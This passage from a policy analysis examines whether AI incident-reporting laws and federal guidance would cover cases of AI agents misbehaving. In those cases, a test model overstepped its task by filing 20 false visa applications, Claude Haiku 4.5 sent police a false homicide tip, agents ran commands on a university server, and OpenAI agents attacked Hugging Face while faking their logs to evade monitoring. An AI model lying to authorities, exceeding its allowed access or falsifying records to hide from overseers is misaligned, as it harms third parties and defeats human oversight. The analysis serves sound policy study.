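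Deceiving the developer is the only item on this list that a company must report even if no harm has occurred. The model may have falsely told Anthropic that it had completed the practice form. But this could easily have been a mistake, and it would be weak evidence about the risk of mass death. The law exempts deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test. Anthropic did not need this exemption, which would not have covered a form-filling exercise.

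The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only certain kinds of conduct. It includes cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, but not lying to a government. If a model flooded a visa system with false forms, that would count only if it fell under another category, such as evading its developer's control, and only if the damage were enormous.

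Anthropic therefore had no duty to report the visa applications to California. It also had no duty to report the false homicide tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that may not meet the computing threshold, the model lied to the police rather than to its developer, and nobody was hurt. If officers acting on the tip had injured someone during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control.

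California officials have said that a much more serious incident, an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, did not have to be reported under SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a legislative hearing about the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant the law to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

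The text mostly supports Snow's view, though that view is not a court ruling. The attack injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage. The best argument against Snow's view is that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The state would then have had to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the attack was too mild to meet the threshold, the 20 web forms were far below it.

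OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. This change would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps the incident in which Claude ran commands on a university server. It would not cover the visa applications or the police tip, because a model that submits a false form on a public page does not obtain anyone's confidential information.

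A report to California would not necessarily have informed the public either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act could not have required a report in October, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same computing threshold and four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53. The RAISE Act would not require a report of the visa applications or the police tip even if they happened after it took effect.

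New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. A developer must notify a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours, as in California. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which would include a model on sale there, like Haiku 4.5, but not necessarily an unreleased test model.

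Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed adopting California's 15-day deadline and requiring reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators insisted on the shorter deadline and the "reasonably believe" trigger. These changes would matter in a case like the police tip, which Anthropic detected on 28 September and reported to the Philadelphia police nine days later. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have passed on about 1 October and California's on 13 October.

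The legislature's original bill was also broader. The San Francisco Public Press describes it as covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author said it could include events that had not yet led to harm. The visa applications came closer to fitting that wording, but a company could still have argued that a false application is poor evidence of such a risk.

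Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to using computing power as the test at all. They argue that New York should judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting it operates in. By those criteria, a modest model with a browser and access to government websites would deserve attention. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

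Both states may let developers comply by following federal reporting rules or guidance, if those are at least about as strict as the state's own. New York would also want copies of the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts Illinois as another state with a framework inspired by SB 53.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has a lower harm threshold than the two state laws. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (artificialintelligenceact.eu,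 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the definition for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but does not cover the separate duty on providers of general-purpose models.

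The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is voluntary and which Anthropic has signed, sets the deadlines. They run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
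| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covered the visa model, because the model's training computation is unknown and the act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Anthropic never meant the form-filling exercise to be such a test, but the model's browser could reach a real government website. Signatories of the code also promise to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

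On the known facts, Anthropic had no evident duty to report the applications to the AI Office, because they did not meet the harm requirement. They hurt nobody, damaged no property and disrupted no infrastructure. They were not a cybersecurity breach either, because the form was open to the public. The one possible exception is harm to fundamental rights. If the model had entered a real European's passport details, someone might argue that Anthropic had breached EU data protection law, but there is no evidence that the model did so, and that law might not apply to a test in the United States. The police tip led to none of the listed harms either, although the exemption for early testing would not have applied to it because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market.

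The code also defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies have to include data on them only when reporting a serious incident that seems connected. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable in their own right and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover a failed cyberattack. But even in the worst case, the visa forms could not have killed 50 people or shut down a power grid, so they were not near misses in that sense. A law meant to cover the forms would also have to include smaller harms, such as false statements to public bodies.

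The EU's lower harm threshold mattered in the Hugging Face case. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI.

### False statements and visa fraud

A company can be liable for an incident it had no duty to report. The offences closest to the visa applications and the tip all depend on what somebody knew or intended.

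| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the federal government | Making a materially false statement to an agency | Knowing and wilful |
| Visa fraud | Certifying a material falsehood in a visa application under penalty of perjury | Knowing |
| Computer fraud | Accessing a computer without authorisation, usually to obtain information or cause damage | Intentional access |
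| False reports to police in Pennsylvania | Pretending to have information about an offence | Knowing that one has none |

The 20 applications fairly clearly show the conduct required for visa fraud, since each carried a false certification. The State Department processed none of the forms, but that would not be a complete defence, because a false statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if it never does. The Philadelphia tip matches the Pennsylvania offence even more closely, since the model claimed to recall seeing someone it had never seen.

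The difficulty is finding a person who knew about the applications. Federal criminal statutes apply to "whoever" does what they prohibit, and the law defines that word to include companies and individuals but not software. A company usually commits a crime through employees acting within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew about the applications before September. Someone had told a model to fill in a form as a test, but doing that is not making a false statement to the government.

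Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and cyber laws, arguing that an AI company "recklessly or knowingly" allowed a system's misconduct. For the visa applications, recklessness would be easier to argue than knowledge, especially for the 19 that the model sent after Anthropic had disclosed its July incidents. But having a general warning about hacking tests is not the same as knowing that a form-filling model is applying for visas, and carelessness does not usually satisfy a statute that requires knowledge.

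Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness instead. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that this requires someone to believe that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Deliberate avoidance seems unlikely here. Although Anthropic had the transcripts of these runs all along, it was searching millions of others for misconduct at the time.

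One could also try to attribute the model's own state of mind to the company. This would depend on whether the model knew that the form was real, which is unresolved. Even if its transcript shows that it did, a court would have to decide whether such text is evidence of knowledge in the legal sense. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that rules based on intention could shield people who use AI, and propose holding those people to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead.

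None of this protects someone who deliberately has an agent file false visa forms, because federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves.

Keeping quiet after finding the applications could have created a separate legal problem for Anthropic, because the false statements law also covers concealing a material fact from the government. But in *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned concealment convictions because the defendant had no clear legal duty to disclose the facts. The task force's claim that companies have "obligations" would be weak support for a concealment charge. In any case, Anthropic itself told the State Department about the applications.

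### Computer misuse

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits certain kinds of intentional access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation largely as a question of whether a person is allowed to access the system. The State Department's form was open to anyone with a browser, so access was permitted, and giving a false answer does not make that access unauthorised.

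If the form was the DS-160, a prosecutor could call the CAPTCHA on its first page a barrier that the model bypassed, though it protects only a blank form. The university server is a much stronger case, because running commands on another organisation's machine is unauthorised access in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors would still need to show that a person or company intended the access, and nobody has reported that Anthropic told its model to break into the server.

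### Civil claims and investigations

Negligence fits these cases better because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and caused harm by failing to take reasonable precautions. They could point to the live internet access and the lack of any alert after the May application. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

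But negligence requires damage, and so far there is little. The State Department might claim the cost of finding and deleting 20 records, and the Philadelphia police might claim a few hours of staff time. A person whose passport details appeared on one of the forms would have a better claim if that led to a refused visa, but nobody has publicly reported such a case. One Senate proposal described by Merken and Scarcella would let the government act before anyone had a loss to sue over, because the Commerce Secretary could ask AI companies for evidence that they were taking precautions under a "duty of care".

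By early December 2026, no investigation, charge or claim over the visa applications or the police tip had become public. The known inquiries are about hacking. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. The EU's AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI about that attack and to Anthropic about its models' access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

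## The federal reporting system that followed

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October, six days after telling AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". There it adopted a charter that, according to Stan, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027.

Two decisions at the meeting could help put the demand into practice. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary among the task force's leaders, got the job of building a system for AI labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks "and other issues". The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The visa applications, which prompted the demand, would fit best under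 the last of these topics. In Michael's system they would have to go under "other issues", because a false form on a public page is not a breach, a hack or a jailbreak.

Michael was still working on the system in mid-November, when he discussed standard reporting protocols at another White House meeting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. On 3 December, the task force and the companies behind the September accord agreed on a set of dates, but none were for his system. Eight weeks after the demand, there was no public sign that he had finished a form, set a deadline or chosen an office to receive the reports.

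Companies could also report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and has a general form for this purpose. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency has added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. The catalogue would suit the case in which Claude ran commands on a university's server, but it has no obvious entry for a model that gives false answers on a form anyone can fill in.

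### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, CISA published guidance on AI incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents.

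The visa applications are unlikely to have prompted the federal guidance. NIST had held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, the same month the test model sent its first application. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, connects the guidance to the summer's break-ins, which involved models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But much of the advice also applies to a test in which a model fills in forms.

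| Stage | Practices | What could have helped in the visa runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | A browser that could reach only the practice site |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | An alert in May, when a test machine contacted the State Department |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Stopping the test after the first application |
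| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before agents resume | Removing live internet access before the August runs |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly | A call to the State Department in the spring instead of October |

The first practice would have helped the most. It includes limiting an agent's network access "via a strict allowlist where possible", so that the agent can contact only listed addresses, and routing any necessary traffic through a gateway that the company monitors. With such a list, the model could not have opened the real visa form, however it interpreted its task.

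Under the same practice, developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. This standard is stricter than the one Anthropic applied to itself in July, when it described its first incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. If developers must expect agents to exploit operational failures, they need a second barrier in case the first fails.

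The monitoring advice will be harder to follow. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts supports his point, since no company could hire enough people to read that many. People can only check samples and the cases an automated monitor has flagged. An allowlist avoids much of this problem because a simple program can enforce it.

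It is unclear whether Anthropic would have thought the practices applied to the visa test. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations running "highly capable" agents on long tasks with little human supervision. 杨's summary describes the model as less capable than Anthropic's best, and filling in a form is a fairly short task. The agencies say the practices may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents, but don't mention weaker agents with access to real websites.

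### Whether the visa applications were a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These limits must be ones that the operator (whoever runs the agent) imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The event can occur in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

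An older NIST definition describes a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates laws, security policies or rules on acceptable use. The agencies explain that an AI causes a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident affects a computer system or its data. The same event can be both, as when Claude ran commands on the university's server. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside hacking include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised "communications or interactions with external parties". Sending a government department 20 false forms is an interaction of that kind.

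Hoefer (2026) concludes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications look "a lot like" a control incident. Hoefer treats the story of the broken practice form as established, which it isn't, but the conclusion mostly holds when checked against the definition.

The agencies do not say what makes an action "significant". They leave a common severity score to future work and ask each company to set its own criteria in the meantime. "Significant" describes the agents' actions rather than the consequences, and the definition explicitly includes events with no outside effect, so the applications could qualify even though the State Department processed none of the forms. Certifying false answers to a federal agency 20 times seems significant enough, though the single application in May is less clear.

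The NSA's own summary makes this less certain. Its press release four days later described control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). A company could use that wording to argue that a false form nobody processed is not an incident. The joint text deserves more weight because it contains the definition and all three agencies agreed on it. Still, more careful drafting could have avoided this argument, which would matter a good deal if reporting became compulsory.

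An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If Anthropic told the model to complete a practice form and it completed the real one, the action was uninstructed. This is less clear if the task was badly worded, since a model told only to "fill in the visa application form" arguably did as it was told. But the mention of implicit policies suggests that the agencies care about what the operator meant as well as what it wrote.

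The exclusion for attackers covers cases such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. It also covers a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret signal. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so such an attack cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. Nobody has suggested that an attacker had any part in the visa applications.

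The exclusion makes sense because protecting an agent from attackers requires different measures from correcting one that oversteps on its own. But the company may not know at first which problem it has. A model misled by a malicious page and a model that improvised can send the same form to the same website, and somebody has to study the transcript to tell the two cases apart. If the company waits to report the event until it has classified it, the people affected have to wait too. Michael's system would avoid part of this difficulty because it is meant to cover jailbreaks and hacks as well.

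The hardest question is whether the model "compromised" anything. Anthropic seems to have put no technical barrier between the browser and the State Department's page. The model may have got past a CAPTCHA, but that belonged to the State Department, and the definition concerns limits imposed by the operator. The only limit left to consider is a policy that the model should use the practice form. If the visa form was the one a model had explicit orders not to submit, the policy was explicit and the model broke it. If not, the policy was implicit, but anyone who supplies a practice form clearly intends the agent to leave the real one alone. The applications were therefore probably a control incident.

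The false homicide tip could have done more harm, but it is less clearly a control incident because Anthropic had not forbidden Claude Haiku 4.5 to submit forms. The tip counts as one only if there was an implicit rule against lying to the police. Most people would say there was, but Anthropic is the main source of evidence about its own unwritten rules, and it has an interest in whether the tip counts.

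This is a weakness in the definition, which compares an agent's behaviour only with its operator's limits and ignores the rules or interests of the people the agent affects. If two companies run the same agent and it sends the same false tip, the company that prohibited false statements has a clear control incident, while the company that never considered the matter has a debatable one. Counting control incidents could therefore make careful companies look worse than careless ones.

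A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, if the practice page failed in an earlier run and the model opened the State Department's site but then gave up, that was a near-miss, and it would have been useful to know about it before May.

Here, a near miss is an event that came close to a loss of control, rather than close to harm. In the British test, a human maintainer prevented harm by refusing an agent's malicious code, but the event was a full control incident because the agent had already exceeded its limits. The EU's code instead defines near misses by how close they came to serious harm, so the visa applications would not count as one.

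### Telling the affected parties, the government and the public

The agencies' last three practices cover reporting. A company should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Anthropic had taken those three steps in the same order a week earlier. Its delay came before those steps, when it either had not found the applications or had not told anyone about them.

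The agencies also want companies to set up channels for receiving incident reports from outsiders. Such a channel could have shortened the Hugging Face case. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. But a victim can use such a channel only if it knows whose agent was involved. A clerk who noticed a strange visa application would have had no reason to call Anthropic, because nothing in an ordinary form identifies the AI that filled it in.

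Hoefer also describes the record that companies should keep, which includes tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a reconstruction of the agents' actions. Such a record could answer most of the open questions about the visa applications. It would show whether the practice page failed, how many runs led to a real submission and what the model wrote before it opened the State Department's site. Publishing those findings would not require releasing the full transcripts or anyone's passport details.

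None of this is compulsory, although the task force had told companies on 9 October that notification was "not optional". One week later, three federal agencies listed notifying the government as the ninth of ten voluntary practices. Hoefer suggests that the two efforts cover different ground, since the task force deals with incidents broadly and the practices deal with agents that cross their operators' limits. That does not explain why notification is voluntary under the practices but supposedly mandatory under the task force's statement. The visa applications come under both, so a company in Anthropic's position would have faced this conflict.

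The practices are probably the more accurate guide to a company's legal position, because the task force identified no law behind its demand. Voluntary guidance can still have legal consequences. A government contract can require a company to follow it, and a claimant in a negligence case can cite it as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. The practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began as a voluntary document in 2014. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework in 2017, but it is still voluntary for most private companies.

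Compulsory reporting can take years to begin, even after a statute passes. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The rule that puts it into effect will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that CISA had missed its legal deadline by July, and Mascellino reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November. The rule is aimed at organisations that suffer cyber incidents, so it would not have required Anthropic to report forms that its own model sent to somebody else.

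### Why companies might prefer not to write things down

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that other developers need these facts to prevent the next incident, and that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor needs them to build a case.

A frank report on the visa case would have to cover whether anyone had considered the risk to government websites after the July break-ins and, if so, why the form-filling test still had live access in August. If an engineer had raised the problem and a manager had put off fixing it, other companies could learn from the mistake. A claimant could use the same account to show negligence. Prosecutors currently have no evidence that anyone at Anthropic knew what the model was doing, and they would look for it in the report.

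The practices could make this kind of evidence more common. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before deciding. This should lead to better decisions, because executives can delay a project when an engineer can't. It would also leave a record whenever a named executive knew of a danger and went ahead.

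American courts generally do not let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to reports that investigate the accident. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give claimants a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's outside lawyers had helped commission it. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep such reports short and to discuss the worst findings aloud instead of writing them down.

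Liability also leads companies to spend money on preventing harm by their agents, because they must pay for any harm that occurs. Porcaro proposed in July that courts treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a category the law has long used for activities such as blasting with explosives. Whoever carries out such an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Porcaro argues that advanced AI fits because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure.

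Under a rule like this, which lawyers call strict liability, a claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness. Admitting that a manager had ignored a warning would therefore do a company less harm, but admitting that an incident had happened would be riskier, because that fact alone could be enough to win damages. Companies would then have more reason to hide incidents, though less reason to hide the mistakes behind them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, raises other objections, including that such a rule could curtail open-source AI and might not work. The rule would have changed little for the visa applications, since a claimant would still need to have suffered damage in order to sue.

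### The November proposal to limit liability

According to Emergent, the task force recommended in mid-November that federal agencies ease their liability policies for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report critical security incidents. Officials said at a closed meeting that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. They urged agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability, and these limits could last longer than the first 12 months.

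Emergent is a software company with a news blog. Its account relies on an unnamed administration official and doesn't include the text of the recommendation. The account dates the announcement to 14 November, a Saturday, but describes a meeting on a Thursday, so the meeting probably took place on 12 November. The outline is plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording.

Emergent calls the recommendation a reversal of the October threats. The tone certainly changed, but the administration's approach may have changed less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported the day after the 9 October statement that the White House wanted lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. A limit on *regulatory* liability would still allow most of those lawsuits, because an agency can promise not to bring its own case but can't cancel a citizen's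 right to sue or stop California's Attorney General from investigating.

The argument for the proposal is strong because the government depends so heavily on companies for information, as it did with the visa applications. If a hidden incident had a 5% chance of being discovered, a purely self-interested company would report it only if being caught would hurt the company more than 20 times as much as reporting it. To make reporting worthwhile, the government can increase the penalty for hiding incidents, improve the chance of discovery or make reporting less damaging to the company. It currently has no clear penalty and no inspectors, which leaves the last option.

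US aviation has worked this way for decades. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. Congress has given similar protection to cyber reports under the 2022 act. Claimants cannot use those reports as evidence in court, and regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information obtained only through them.

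That protection comes from a statute, whereas the task force has only asked agencies to hold back, and an agency can change its mind. The time limit is also a problem because the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty. A company that reports an incident in March 2027 could face a case about it in 2029, with its own report as the main evidence. A careful lawyer would want the protection to last as long as the government can sue over the incident, but Emergent's account doesn't make clear whether it would.

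Senators from both parties, by contrast, called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, so that they would have more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, had anticipated conflicts over who would pay when the administration embraced liability as a way to enforce safety. Those conflicts are harder to resolve if agencies withdraw just as victims begin to look for help.

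A more basic objection is that a company could use a report to escape the consequences of recklessness. The aviation system deals with this through exceptions, and an AI version could do the same by protecting only companies that report promptly, repair the damage and did not knowingly take the risk. Anthropic would probably have qualified for protection over the police tip, which it reported nine days after detecting it, if the deadline were counted from detection. Whether it qualified over the visa applications would depend on the exact day in late September when it found them.

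The proposal also may not cover cases like these. According to Emergent, it concerns "critical security incidents", and a false form that nobody processed is arguably neither critical nor a security incident. If agencies read the phrase narrowly, companies would be protected for reporting a serious hack but not a small lapse that might have warned of one.

### Proposals from outside the government

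The best-known outside proposal is GovAI's recommendation that near-misses become reportable in their own right. The federal practices already go part of the way by creating a voluntary channel for them. The difficulty is the number of reports. Anthropic's first pass over its transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Most were presumably harmless, but under a broad reading of "reasonably foreseeable" risk, a company could have to report thousands of runs in which an agent opened the wrong page and closed it, and officials would struggle to find the important reports among them.

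It would help if companies reported monthly totals and wrote a full account only for new kinds of failure. The totals would have to include the number of runs searched. Otherwise, a company that searched a million runs and found 50 near-misses would look worse than one that searched a thousand and found two, even though its rate was 40 times lower.

Almost everything known about the visa applications comes from Anthropic or from officials it briefed. Independent investigation would address this problem, and the federal practices encourage companies to work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and would prefer more established cybersecurity firms. Those firms are well suited to investigating break-ins, but nobody broke into the State Department. The important question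 in the visa case is why a model chose the real form, which is closer to METR's kind of work.

CyberScoop, where Johnson writes, reports that a bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI. Such a body could demand evidence that a private auditor has to ask for. The nearest model in aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board. People can speak to it more frankly because claimants cannot use its accident reports in suits for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. The main doubt is whether a federal body would stay independent. The government created a Cyber Safety Review Board to review serious hacks after an order by President Biden in 2021, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies. Congress could give a new board more protection,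 but a body limited to hacks would still have no authority over a false visa application.

Dattani (2026) proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading AI companies insure one another. Their mutual insurer would enforce standards, fund joint safety research, and have members review each other's incidents. Because their own money would be at stake, each company would have a reason to care whether the others were careful. American nuclear operators formed a peer review body for similar reasons after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it still inspects their plants.

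The idea's weakness is that insurers pay attention to losses, and the 20 visa forms produced no known claim. A mutual insurer would have had little financial reason to study them unless it saw them as a sign of something more expensive. AI companies also compete directly, which nuclear plants serving different regions mostly don't, so they might hesitate to show each other how their models and tests work. Peer review in the nuclear industry is largely confidential, so the arrangement could make companies safer without the police in Philadelphia learning anything sooner.

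Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices covers coordinating with affected parties, and another includes a channel for hearing from them, but the practices are voluntary and victims can't enforce them. If a company decides that a false police tip is not a control incident, the guidance gives the police no right to be told about it.

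A legal duty to notify victims would fix that, and it would help most in cases like the tip, where a short phone call lets the recipient discard false information. But early notices will sometimes be wrong. A company that must call within a day may alarm an organisation over an agent that never reached its systems, and after several such calls the organisation may stop taking them seriously. The company may also be unable to identify the victims. If a made-up passport number on a visa form matched a real person's, only the State Department could discover that.

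Some of these disagreements arise because people want reports for different reasons. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to stated public purposes. Under the same approach for AI agents, a warning to a victim should arrive within hours and can be very short. A report for other developers can wait a few weeks while the company works out the cause, and it doesn't need to name the victim. A regulator deciding on a penalty needs names, dates, and evidence of what people knew. A single report that must do all this will tend to arrive too late for the victim and be too guarded for other developers.

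Separate reports would cost more to prepare, and a small company might find even one difficult. They would also be hard to keep separate, because a prosecutor who learns that a frank technical report exists will want to read it. NIST could take up this question in its planned work, which includes sharing information about incidents, updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying which duties fall on a model's developer, on the business that deploys it and on its users. Clarifying those duties matters for the many agents that customers run outside any developer's tests. If one of these agents files a false visa application, the developer may never see the transcript, and the customer may not know that they can report it to anyone.
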